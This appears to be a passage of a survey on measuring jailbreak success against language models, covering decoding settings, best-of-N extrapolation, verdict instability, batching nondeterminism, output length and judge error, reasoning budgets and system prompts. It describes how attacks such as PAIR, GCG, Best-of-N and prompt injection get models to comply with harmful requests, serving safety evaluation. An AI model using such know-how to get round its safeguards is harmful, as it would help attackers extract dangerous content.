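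A share above 90% does not mean that more than 90% of sampled responses are harmful. In the example, top-k sampling would start an answer only about 1% of the time, yet a harmful answer could still exceed the oracle's threshold. Lin and colleagues interpret top-p results as measuring how strongly safety training concentrates probability on refusals, and top-k results as measuring whether the model can produce other responses at all. Part of the gap may also come from the threshold, Lₙ, which depends on the decoding strategy. It is lower when probability is spread over more tokens, so a less likely response can qualify under top-k.

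For 30 of the 128 requests, BOA found no harmful response under the default settings but found one under the alternatives. Lin and colleagues see this as support for Huang and colleagues' hypothesis that safety training overfits to the default decoding settings. A simpler explanation is that the default settings leave fewer paths to search, and that many of the searches ran out of time. Neither explanation implies that top-k results will always be high. Latent adversarial training is a defence that trains a model against disturbances to its internal states. For a model trained this way, BOA found no harmful responses under default decoding and found them for only 2.3% of requests with k = 5.

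Testing an attack with greedy decoding can miss harmful responses that the oracle finds. On Qwen 3, prompts from one attack succeeded for 13% of requests under greedy decoding, while BOA found harmful responses to 47% of the same prompts. On Llama 3.1, with a different attack, the figures were 25% and 39%. The gap reflects different definitions of success as well as different settings, because the greedy test checks one response, while the oracle counts a prompt as successful if any sufficiently likely response is harmful.

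### Predicting the rate for many attempts

An attacker can make thousands of attempts, but testing every request that often is expensive. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, study how to estimate the at-least-one rate from fewer samples. If s of n responses to a request succeed, an unbiased estimate for K attempts is

1 − C(n − s, K) / C(n, K)

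where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K responses from n. The formula gives the share of all possible sets of K responses that contain at least one success. With one success in ten responses, for example, the estimate for five attempts is 50%, because half of all sets of five include the successful response.

This only works if K is no larger than n. For larger K, inserting the measured share s/n for p in 1 − (1 − p)^K tends to give results that are too low. A request with a true success probability of 1% per sample has a 37% chance of producing no success in 100 samples. The formula then gives 0% for any K, although the true chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is almost 100%.

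Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by estimating how the probabilities are distributed over all requests. They assume a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, and fit it to the number of successes for each request. A request with no successes then counts as one whose probability is probably low, and not as one that can never succeed. If R(n) is the at-least-one rate measured over n attempts, their method, SABER, predicts the rate over a larger number K as

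R(K) ≈ 1 − (1 − R(n)) · (n/K)^a

where a is the shape parameter that describes how many requests have probabilities close to zero. The smaller a is, the more such requests there are, and the more slowly the rate rises. If 80% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts, the formula predicts 91% after 1,000 attempts for a = 0.37, but only 86% for a = 0.16.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two models and two judges. They sampled each request 10,000 times to establish the true success rates, then used 100 samples per request to predict the rate over 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the substitute formula. The beta distribution passed a test of fit for 9 of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. In the other three, unusually many requests almost always or almost never succeeded.

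The ranking of attacks can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that uses a specially trained model had a higher single-attempt success rate than random changes to the text (about 27% against 15%, as implied by the fitted distributions), but the random changes had overtaken it by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests, against 75% for the trained attack. The trained attack does well on some requests but almost never works on others, where further attempts help little.

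When K is large, the hardest requests determine the rate. Two requests with success probabilities of 25% and 75% per attempt are both practically certain to succeed within 50 attempts, so the difference between them no longer matters. Over 1,000 attempts, a request with a probability of 0.1% succeeds 63% of the time, while one with 0.01% succeeds less than 10% of the time. Kazdan and colleagues, who also fit a beta distribution, therefore draw more samples for the requests that look hardest. In simulations, this helped most when a few very hard requests were mixed with many easy ones.

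They also criticise the common shortcut of plotting the rate against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales and extending a straight line. The points on such a plot all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The relationship may also not be a straight line, or may become one only beyond the range the tester measured.

Biroli's model, from September 2026, goes further and predicts that no straight line exists. It assumes that the chance of success for a given version of a prompt is

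p = exp(−α − η/T)

where T is the temperature, α is an obstacle that belongs to the request, and η is an obstacle that changes with each random alteration of the prompt. Very low probabilities are rarer in this model than under a beta distribution, so the slope on the logarithmic plot steepens as attempts accumulate. Biroli's measurements on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct agree: the exponent that should have stayed constant rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred.

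Biroli fitted both statistical models on up to 100 altered versions of each request and predicted the share of requests that would remain unbroken after up to 10,000. Biroli's predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while those from Feng and colleagues' method were off by a factor of 1.7 on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1.9 on the 7-billion-parameter one. The difference has little effect on the success rate against the smaller Qwen model, because the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and beyond that fewer than 0.1% of requests remained unbroken. Biroli tested only open models with up to 9 billion parameters.

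Very long extrapolations from a limited set of requests are unreliable under any model. Once all but the hardest request have almost certainly succeeded, the remaining failures depend on that one request, so further attempts measure its difficulty more than that of harmful requests in general. With 400 requests and the Granite judge, this happened after roughly 100 attempts on the smaller Qwen model.

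In Biroli's model, the chance of success also depends on how the attempts are divided between new versions of a prompt and repeated responses to the same version. Suppose half of all altered versions of a request succeed 20% of the time and the other half never do. Ten versions with one response each give a 65% chance of at least one success. Ten responses to a single version give only 45%, because half the time that version cannot succeed. "Ten attempts" is therefore ambiguous without a description of what changed between them.

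### How temperature enters the predictions

Feng and colleagues' method has no term for temperature. They sampled the tested models at temperature 1 without a system prompt, and state that the fitted values describe one combination of attack, model and judge. A tester who changes the temperature must collect new samples and refit the distribution. The new distribution can be very different even if its average is the same, as the ten-request example shows.

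Biroli's formula includes temperature only in the term for η. In measurements at five temperatures, the typical α stayed roughly constant while the η term shrank in proportion to 1/T, as the formula requires, so data from temperature 1 could predict success at four other temperatures. Under the formula, no temperature can raise the chance of success above exp(−α). For the smaller Qwen model, the average α is 1.81, which gives a ceiling of about 16% per attempt for a typical request. In practice, responses may become incoherent before the success rate approaches that ceiling.

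All these models assume that every request has some chance of success, so they predict a success rate that approaches 100% with enough attempts. The assumption is reasonable when the software samples from the whole vocabulary or the attack keeps changing the prompt. It fails for a fixed prompt under greedy decoding, where a request that is refused once will in principle always be refused. It can also fail under top-p sampling, which may remove every token that would begin an answer. In the ten-request example, the low-temperature rate stays at 20% however many samples the tester draws, but a beta distribution fitted to the same results would predict a slow rise towards 100%.

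A deployed model receives far more requests than any test can include. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) forecasts how the risk of harmful output grows with the scale of deployment, using the probabilities of such output for a set of test queries. The forecast depends on the test queries being representative of those the model will later receive, including the rare ones most likely to produce harm.

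## Whether a repeated test gives the same verdict

A setting can shift an attack success rate, make a single run less reliable, or do both. Suppose a model always refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests, always answers 10, and answers each of the other 10 half the time. The expected success rate is 15%. Two runs will disagree on about five requests, but nearly every run will give a rate between 12% and 18%, because most of the changes cancel. A setting that made the model answer all ten uncertain requests every time would raise the rate to 20%, and repeated runs would give the same verdict on every request.

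Unstable verdicts therefore have little effect on an overall success rate. They matter more when a tester wants to know whether the model answers a particular request, or whether an update has stopped it from doing so.

### How often verdicts change

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026; first appeared December 2025) measured how often the verdict on the same request changes across random seeds and temperatures. The study tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 plain harmful requests from the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered each request at four temperatures with five seeds per temperature, which gave 70,080 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request "flips" if its responses do not all get the same label.

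| Model | Flips across all 20 responses | Temperature 0, five seeds | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |

The first column reflects changes in both temperature and seed, while the others reflect changes in seed alone. The first column also covers more responses per request, and a request counts as flipped if even one response gets a different label from the usual one. If each response has a 5% chance of this, the request flips in 23% of tests with five responses and 64% of tests with 20.

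Larsen's Safety Stability Index (SSI) gives less weight to single deviations. For a request with N responses, it is the share that have the most common label:

SSI = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / N

The index is 1 if all responses agree and about 1/3 if they split evenly among the three labels. Larsen calls a request unstable if the index is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of 20 responses agree. By this standard, 6.7% of requests were unstable for Gemma 3 and 12.0% for Qwen 2.5. The index, calculated separately for each temperature and averaged over the models, fell from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1.

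For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also checked how often a single response's label matched the majority label of the five responses at the same temperature, this time with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. The labels matched for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. With three responses instead of one, agreement at temperature 1 rose to 94.8%.

These figures are somewhat too favourable, because the sampled response also counts towards the majority. If a request is equally likely to get either of two labels, one response matches the majority of its own group of five 69% of the time, but it matches a new response only 50% of the time. The single-response figure is the average SSI at that temperature, since a randomly picked response has the majority label with that probability.

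### How much of this affects attack success rates

Many of the flips are between refusal and partial compliance, so a test that counts only full compliance as a success would record fewer flips. When Larsen merged partial compliance with refusal, the average flip rate across the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Merging partial compliance with full compliance instead lowered the rate to 17.8%.

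Much of the instability comes from copyright requests. Of the 112 requests that a keyword search classed as copyright, 100 (89.3%) were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. Llama 3.1 8B had about 125 unstable requests in total under the Llama judge, so copyright may account for most of them, although the paper's category figures add up to slightly more than that total. A test without copyright requests would probably show fewer flips. Beyer and colleagues, for example, left HarmBench's copyright requests out of their comparison of judges.

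The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, causes some flips because it ran at its default temperature of 1. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave the same response all five times for 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed labels for nine of those requests (5.8%). At least 9 of this model's 81 flips at temperature 0 are therefore judge noise. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the remaining requests, about 51 of the 81 flips would be judge noise. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge gave mixed labels for only 1 of 643 requests with identical responses, so judge noise probably explains few of that model's flips.

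The rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1 (3.0%), even though verdicts were less stable there. Larsen suggests that responses at high temperature may be too incoherent to address the request. If so, the low rate is weak evidence of safety.

Larsen applied no jailbreaks, so the flip rates may not carry over to attacks. Within each model, the requests that got more compliance were also less stable. An attack that makes a model occasionally comply with many requests it had always refused would probably raise the flip rates, while one that works nearly every time would lower them.

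Monteuuis and colleagues ran jailbreak attacks with five different seeds. Success rates differed across seeds by at most 20 percentage points in most configurations, but by 50 points for Best-of-N when the larger judge had to return ten harmful verdicts. They attribute part of this spread to testing only ten requests, so that one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 points. The seed also affects which prompt the attack finds, so the spread reflects more than the tested model's randomness. They recommend averaging over at least three seeds when the absolute rate matters.

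### Why greedy decoding is not fully repeatable

In Larsen's test at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to only 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 17.6%, even though greedy decoding makes no random draws and the seed should therefore have no effect.

The differences start with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision (floating-point arithmetic), so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer evaluates 10²⁰ + 0.1 − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but evaluates 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 0.1 as 0.1. A model performs a vast number of additions for each token. When the two most probable tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one scores higher, and the rest of the response builds on that choice.

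Rounding makes results vary only when the order of additions changes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces these changes mainly to batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The batch size depends on demand, and the programs that do the arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), called kernels, divide long sums differently for different batch sizes. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores on a busy server than on a quiet one, even though the kernels give identical results for identical batches. According to *LLM-42* (2026), these small differences spread through the model's layers and from one token to the next until they change the output.

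Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the effect by asking a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fastest version of this fix took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

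Splitting a model over several GPUs may also cause variation. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the same prompt sometimes got different responses with top-k sampling at k = 1, which should be the same as greedy decoding. One response had the word "behavior" where another had "thoughts and behaviors". They ruled out a bug in their own code and suspect that the variation came from automatically splitting the model over four GPUs and using a 16-bit number format. As a result, some requests had a measured success probability between 0 and 1, when it should have been exactly 0 or 1.

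Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their components, have another source of variation between repeated tests. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the choice of components can depend on the other requests in the batch.

Users of commercial models cannot guarantee identical responses by setting the temperature to 0. Monteuuis and colleagues sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two Anthropic models at that setting. The responses matched exactly in 98.5% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures don't measure how often a refusal would turn into an answer, because two refusals with different wording get the same verdict.

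Testers who run models themselves can now remove most of the variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, adopted the lab's approach. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this from fixing the seed, which controls only the random draws, so the same seed can still select a different token if the probabilities change slightly between runs. *Vosti* (2026) argues that the software that schedules requests and stores earlier computations must also behave consistently, because a reliable kernel cannot make up for different inputs. Exact repetition still requires the same model, software and type of GPU, as *DiFR* notes, so a second laboratory with other hardware may get different text.

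### How often batching changes a refusal

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether these numerical differences change verdicts as well as wording. Three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters answered the same prompts at temperature 0 under different batch conditions. An automatic scorer recorded a changed verdict for 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of the prompts that test ability. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and considered only 17 genuine. Many of the rest were refusals in different words. The corrected rate is about 0.16%, but it depends on one person's reading.

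In a larger comparison of 15 models, the automatically scored rate ranged from 0.00% to 2.39%. There were 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. Models whose wording changed more often with the batch also had more verdict changes.

Kadadekar also reran 55 cases that had changed before. Of these, 22 changed again with the standard kernels, but none did with kernels that keep the order of additions fixed, and the text also stayed identical with those kernels. This is good evidence that batching caused those changes, at least for these small models on one type of GPU.

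The flip rates of 4.9% to 12.0% in Larsen's test at temperature 0 are much higher than Kadadekar's 0.16%, but the figures are not directly comparable. Larsen compared five responses, used three labels and did not correct the judge's errors, while Kadadekar's manual check removed most of the apparent changes. For plain requests, numerical noise therefore probably has little effect on an overall success rate. It could matter more for an attack that stops searching as soon as compliance becomes slightly more likely than refusal, because a rounding difference can reverse such close cases. Neither study tested prompts from such a search.

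### What more responses can and cannot reduce

Even if every verdict were repeatable, a test with few requests would give an imprecise rate. Beyer and colleagues calculate an interval from 41.7% to 58.3% for 75 successes in 150 requests. This interval reflects the choice of requests, because another 150 of the same kind would include more or fewer that succeed. Some published evaluations use only 40 or 50 requests. The 95% interval runs from about 37% to 63% for 25 successes in 50 requests, and from about 46% to 54% for 250 in 500.

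This uncertainty can be large enough to explain a measured difference between models. Beyer and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using counts estimated from a published chart. o1 responded correctly to 92.8% of 250 harmless requests, and Claude to 88.8%. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time, so the public data do not establish that o1 was better at avoiding needless refusals.

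Drawing more responses per request reduces only part of the uncertainty. Let n be the number of requests, m the number of responses to each, and p a request's probability of success. If the requests are a random sample and the responses are independent, the variance of the single-attempt rate is

Var(rate) = (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / m) / n

Var(p) describes how much the requests differ from one another, and E[p(1 − p)] is the average randomness of a single response. More responses per request shrink only the second term, while more requests shrink both. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error for 150 requests in three invented cases, each with an expected rate of 50%.

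| Success probabilities | 1 response each | 5 responses each | Unlimited responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the requests always succeed, half never do | ±8.0 points | ±8.0 points | ±8.0 points |
| Half succeed 90% of the time, half 10% | ±8.0 points | ±6.8 points | ±6.4 points |
| Every request succeeds 50% of the time | ±8.0 points | ±3.6 points | 0 |

In the middle case, 600 requests with one response each would give a margin of ±4.0 points, which is smaller than any number of responses to 150 requests could give. Repeats add almost no information under greedy decoding, which is one reason Beyer and colleagues object to using it in safety tests.

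Treating repeated responses as new requests makes a result look more precise than it is. Monteuuis and colleagues calculate their intervals from the number of request and seed pairs. Ten requests with five seeds each would count as 50 observations, and a rate of 50% would have an interval from 37% to 63%. If every seed led to the same verdict for a given request, there would be only ten independent observations, and the interval would run from 24% to 76%.

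Repeats are more useful for comparing two settings on the same requests, because much of the variation in difficulty between requests cancels out. If the claim is only about those requests, the only remaining uncertainty comes from randomness in the responses, and enough repeats can make it very small. This is how Chouldechova and colleagues measured the effect of temperature to within about a percentage point with only 100 requests. Extending the finding to other harmful requests still requires testing more requests.

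Adding more requests or responses cannot correct a systematic error. If the judge is biased, for example, a larger test narrows the interval around a wrong figure. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish reliability, which concerns random variation, from validity, which is whether the test measures what it should.

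## Output length

How much of a model's reply counts in a jailbreak test depends on how many tokens the model may generate and how many the judge receives. If the model generates 1,000 tokens and the judge reads only the first 512, a refusal that begins at token 600 doesn't affect the verdict. Beyer and colleagues found no consistent standard, since some publications fix the number of tokens generated and others the number judged.

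A 512-token limit on a model's output is not equivalent to a 512-token limit on what the judge reads, because models divide text into tokens differently. One model may fit more words into 512 tokens than another. If the reading limit is counted in the judge's own tokens, the judge receives about the same amount of text from every model.

The generation limit is not part of the model's input, so the model does not shorten its reply to fit, and the software stops generating when it reaches the limit. Under greedy decoding, a reply limited to 50 tokens is therefore the start of the longer reply the model would have given without the limit, apart from small numerical differences between runs. A long attack prompt can also leave less room for the reply. When prompt and reply share 2,048 tokens, as in Nguyen and colleagues' tests of Llama 2 and Vicuna, a prompt of 1,800 tokens leaves fewer than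 250 for the reply.

### The HarmBench experiment

In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of generated tokens could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. They measured this with the keyword-matching metrics common at the time, which count any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. They called comparisons between earlier papers "effectively meaningless" because those papers had not standardised the number of tokens.

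HarmBench generates 512 tokens for every model, a length chosen to stabilize the measured success rate. It also replaces keyword matching with a classifier fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B Chat, which the paper describes as less sensitive to the number of tokens. On hand-labelled replies, the classifier agreed with the human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 69.9% for keyword matching.

### How a limit changes the verdict

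Suppose a model is meant to refuse requests for pancake recipes. The table shows four possible replies, each scored after 50 tokens and again when complete. The content judge in this example makes no mistakes about the text it reads and counts a success only if that text contains a recipe.

| Reply | Keywords, 50 tokens | Keywords, complete | Content judge, 50 tokens | Content judge, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
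| Gives the recipe at once, then adds "I'm sorry, I can't recommend a brand of flour" | Success | Failure | Success | Success |
| Promises a recipe, then refuses | Success | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Refuses, then gives the recipe anyway | Failure | Failure | Failure | Success |
| Describes the history of pancakes, then gives the recipe | Success | Success | Failure | Success |

The model's replies are the same throughout, but with the longer limit the keyword rate falls from three in four to one in four, while the content judge's rate rises from one in four to three in four.

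Scoring more of the same reply can change a keyword-matching result only from success to refusal, because the extra text may contain a refusal phrase but cannot remove one already found. If each stretch of 50 tokens in a helpful answer has an independent 3% chance of including a listed phrase, the metric counts 97% of such answers as successes after 50 tokens and about 74% after 500.

A short limit also makes attacks look more successful if they aim only for a compliant opening. Many attacks search for a prompt that makes the model begin with words such as "Sure, here is". Beyer and colleagues point out that a model can produce the whole target phrase and still "recover" with a safe reply, which a test that stops too early would miss.

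### Behaviour or judge error

Mazeika and colleagues treated output length as a setting to standardise. Chouldechova and colleagues object that length's effect on measured jailbreak success is more likely caused by a faulty judge. Adding text to the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless, unless a later disclaimer undoes the harm. If the measured success rate falls as replies get longer, the judge's error rates have probably changed with length.

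Their formula for judge errors shows how large this effect could be:

expected rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In the following invented example, only the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) change.

| | Short limit | Long limit |
|---|---|---|
| Real probability of success, α | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 95% | 65% |
| FPR | 55% | 25% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 70% | 70% |
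| Expected measured rate | 75% | 45% |

The short limit cuts off late refusals, so the FPR is high. With the long limit, real answers include stray apologies, so the TPR falls. The measured rate drops by 30 points even though the model's behaviour and the judge's overall accuracy of 70% stay the same. Mazeika and colleagues measured about the same accuracy for keyword matching, so judge error alone could plausibly produce an effect as large as theirs.

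Late refusals mostly support the objection. A reader who gets a full recipe followed by a refusal still has the recipe. Under HarmBench's written criteria also, caveats and warnings do not cancel a success if the model did what the request describes.

A reply that promises a recipe and then refuses is harder to classify. The same criteria exclude vague or very short instances but accept a clear attempt, so a careful judge who saw only the opening might count it as a success. That verdict is a false positive if α is the chance that the complete reply is harmful. If α is instead the chance that the first 50 tokens meet the criteria, α itself can fall when the token limit rises, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

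Length can also change the real success rate, because some replies become harmful only late. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, make an argument about visible reasoning that applies to any text. Any reply with harmful content in its first L tokens also has it in its first L + 1 tokens, so the probability of such content cannot fall as L grows. If a criterion counts harmful content anywhere in the reply, a longer limit can therefore raise the real success rate but never lower it. So the objection is convincing for the fall that HarmBench recorded, but a rise could be genuine.

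Older judges were bad at scoring replies that refuse first and then comply. Mazeika and colleagues prompted an uncensored model to write such replies and tested several judges on them. Keyword matching was right 45.2% of the time, the safety classifier Llama Guard 50.8%, and HarmBench's classifier 95.7%. Because the model was prompted to reply this way, these figures do not show how often models do so otherwise. Some later judges have explicit instructions for such cases. For example, the judge prompt in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes the rule that a refusal in one part does not negate harmful content elsewhere.

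Harmful replies also tend to be longer, so a fixed limit cuts them off more often than it does refusals. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, reports this pattern across the models it covers, and *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports it for reasoning models.

### Whether longer replies are harder to judge

Judges are more accurate on longer text in some tests and less accurate in others. *ObjexMT* (2025) tested whether language models could identify the attacker's objective from transcripts of jailbreak conversations. Average accuracy rose from 33% for the shortest quarter of transcripts to 81% for the longest. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) compared judges on six datasets outside jailbreak research. Accuracy generally fell with length on three of them, but the pattern varied by dataset.

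Both studies compared different texts of different lengths, so the content may explain part of the variation. A more direct test would be to cut the same replies at several points, have people label each version, and compare their labels with the automatic judge's. This would show how the judge's errors change with the length limit.

HarmBench's classifier may be less reliable on the long outputs of reasoning models. Jiang and colleagues collected 360 replies from six such models and kept the 272 that people could clearly label as safe or unsafe. HarmBench's classifier was right on 80.9% of them, compared with 93.2% in its original validation. Llama Guard reached 88.2% and keyword matching 70.2%. The two validations used different requests and labelling rules, so length may not explain the whole drop.

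### Judging the whole reply

Beyer and colleagues argue that a test should let the model finish and judge the whole reply, up to the end-of-turn token, because chatbot users usually see complete replies. This would also remove errors caused by cutting replies short, though a judge could still misread the complete text.

Longer replies add more computation to some attacks than to others. PAIR needs up to 60 replies from the tested model and 60 outputs from the model that rewrites the prompt. At 500 tokens each, Beyer and colleagues calculate 60,000 forward passes (single runs through a model) per request, excluding judging. If the tested model's replies averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be 150,000. GCG uses 256,000 forward passes for its search but generates only one final reply, so the same increase in reply length would add less than 1%.

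### When the limit falls inside the reasoning

An ordinary output limit may stop a reasoning model before it begins its answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, describes this problem in capability tests. Testers reuse a limit set for a non-reasoning model, which cuts the reasoning short, and the missing answer scores zero. The guide recommends checking how often outputs hit the limit before trusting a result.

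In a jailbreak test, cutting off a response before the model finishes reasoning can raise or lower the measured success rate. A judge that requires a useful answer counts the attempt as a failure, so the model looks safe. A keyword metric counts it as a success if the unfinished reasoning contains no refusal phrase. A judge that reads the reasoning may also find harmful content that the final answer would have left out.

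Jiang and colleagues' data show how much this last case could matter. The team split the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 models into reasoning and answer and scored each part with Llama Guard. On StrongREJECT requests, 22.4% of outputs had unsafe reasoning but a safe answer, 34.8% were unsafe in both parts, and 1.7% were unsafe only in the answer. Judging the answers would therefore give a success rate of 36.5%, while stopping just before the answers and judging the reasoning would give 57.2%. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, the two rates would be almost equal, at 43.0% and 44.6%.

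*Chain of Risk* (2026) scores a model's reasoning and its final answer separately. Even a single score for the reasoning can hide detail. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) notes that a model may consider an unsafe idea while reasoning and then turn to a safe response.

Testers can leave room for an answer by giving the reasoning its own token limit. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) allowed 16,384 tokens of reasoning. If a model had not finished reasoning by then, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning and let the model generate an answer of up to 1,024 tokens. They judged only the answer.

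Ending the reasoning early could change whether the model refuses, but the study's results suggest that it rarely does. For each prompt, the study cut eight reasoning texts at different points and sampled eight final responses from each shortened version. If q is the share of refusals among those eight responses, 4q(1 − q) measures their disagreement, from 0 when all agree to 1 for an even split. After only the first 20% of the reasoning, average disagreement was already below 0.2, a value that for a single shortened text corresponds to a split of about 95% to 5%.

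### Reasoning budgets

Testers can also vary the amount of reasoning. Wu and colleagues tested reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens on 12 open-weight models. When a model reached its budget, they inserted the end-of-reasoning marker and the words "Final Answer:". When a model stopped early, they added "Wait" to make it continue.

The refusal rate for plain harmful requests hardly changed with the reasoning budget. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every budget. Zaremba and colleagues had also found limited benefit for such requests in OpenAI's o1 models. Longer reasoning helped more against prompt injection, in which text inside a document is meant to override the user's instructions. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the injected instructions at the smallest budget and 75% at the largest. Wu and colleagues attribute this to their prompts, which told the models to ignore such instructions.

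When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the answer, the result for harmful requests reversed, with measured robustness falling by 20 to 40% as the budget grew. They caution that unsafe reasoning does not always create a practical risk, because the risk depends on what the attacker wants and can see.

Jiang and colleagues found a much larger effect when they changed how the reasoning began or ended. They inserted either an empty reasoning section or one sentence saying that little thought was needed, or they repeatedly blocked the end marker to force more reasoning. The table gives the share of safe responses to 310 StrongREJECT requests under greedy decoding.

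| DeepSeek R1 model | Empty | One sentence | Default | Forced longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 95.2% | 71.2% | 19.2% | 31.0% |
| 7 billion | 99.7% | 94.2% | 36.4% | 42.2% |
| 70 billion | 99.7% | 99.7% | 55.3% | 86.9% |

Both less and more reasoning made the outputs safer than the default, so safety did not simply rise or fall with length. Part of the gain from empty reasoning may come from the judging, because the scores cover the reasoning and answer together and an empty reasoning section contains nothing unsafe. But only 22.4% of the R1 models' outputs had been unsafe in the reasoning alone, and the 7-billion-parameter model gained 63 points, so its answers probably became safer too. The gain was smaller on WildJailbreak, where the same model went from 49.6% to 89.2%.

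Ri and colleagues also compared reasoning with no reasoning, but judged only the final answers. They sampled 32 responses per prompt in each mode and compared the majority verdicts. Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same verdict, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where verdicts changed, three of the four models tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests when reasoning was on. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, tended to refuse more.

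Results under attack also conflict. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) found that attacks succeeded more often with reasoning switched on, sometimes even when the model had recognised the request as harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that more reasoning effort increased refusals when models had to infer a harmful aim, although some unsafe responses remained. The first study switched reasoning on, which is a larger change than the second study's increase in reasoning effort.

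## System prompts

Two tests can use the same model, attack and requests and still differ in their system prompts. Four cases are common.

| Case | Example |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | The conversation begins with the user's message |
| Neutral default | "You are a helpful assistant", the default for the early Qwen chat models |
| Default with safety instructions | The original default for Llama 2, which rules out harmful answers |
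| Operator's prompt unrelated to safety | A role such as data analyst or English tutor |

"Default settings" can mean any of the first three cases, depending on the model. HarmBench's rules require each model's own default, so one comparison can include a Llama 2 model with safety instructions and a Qwen model without them.

### Llama 2 and its safety instructions

Llama 2's original default system message told the model to be helpful "while being safe", to avoid harmful, toxic or illegal content, and not to share false information. *Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024) measured how such messages affect jailbreak success on seven models. For each model, the researchers used an automated search to find 300 successful jailbreak prompts under each of three conditions: a long system message containing most of Llama 2's default, a short one containing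 only its first sentence, and no system message. They then replayed each set of prompts under the other two conditions. The table gives the success rates for Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Prompts found with | Replayed with short message | Replayed with long message | Replayed with no message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short message | 100% | 13.7% | 57.7% |
| Long safety message | 34.3% | 100% | 36.3% |
| No message | 31.0% | 7.0% | 100% |

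The paper highlights the fall from 100% to 7.0% in the last row. This exaggerates the protection from the safety message, because each set contains only prompts that had already succeeded under its own condition. Each set therefore starts at 100%, and any change of message can only lower that figure. Even removing the safety instructions lowered success to 36.3% for the prompts found with those instructions in place.

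A fairer comparison uses prompts found under a third condition, the short message. These prompts succeeded 57.7% of the time with no message and 13.7% with the long one. On GPT-3.5, the rates were 80.6% and 38.0%. The safety instructions therefore reduced success on both models by about 43 points rather than 93. On the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model, they made almost no difference (96.3% and 97.0%).

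The success of searched prompts also depends on the exact wording of the system message. When the team replaced the long message with a synonymous one of about the same length, prompts found with the original succeeded only 29.3% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 65.7% when the team did the same with the short message.

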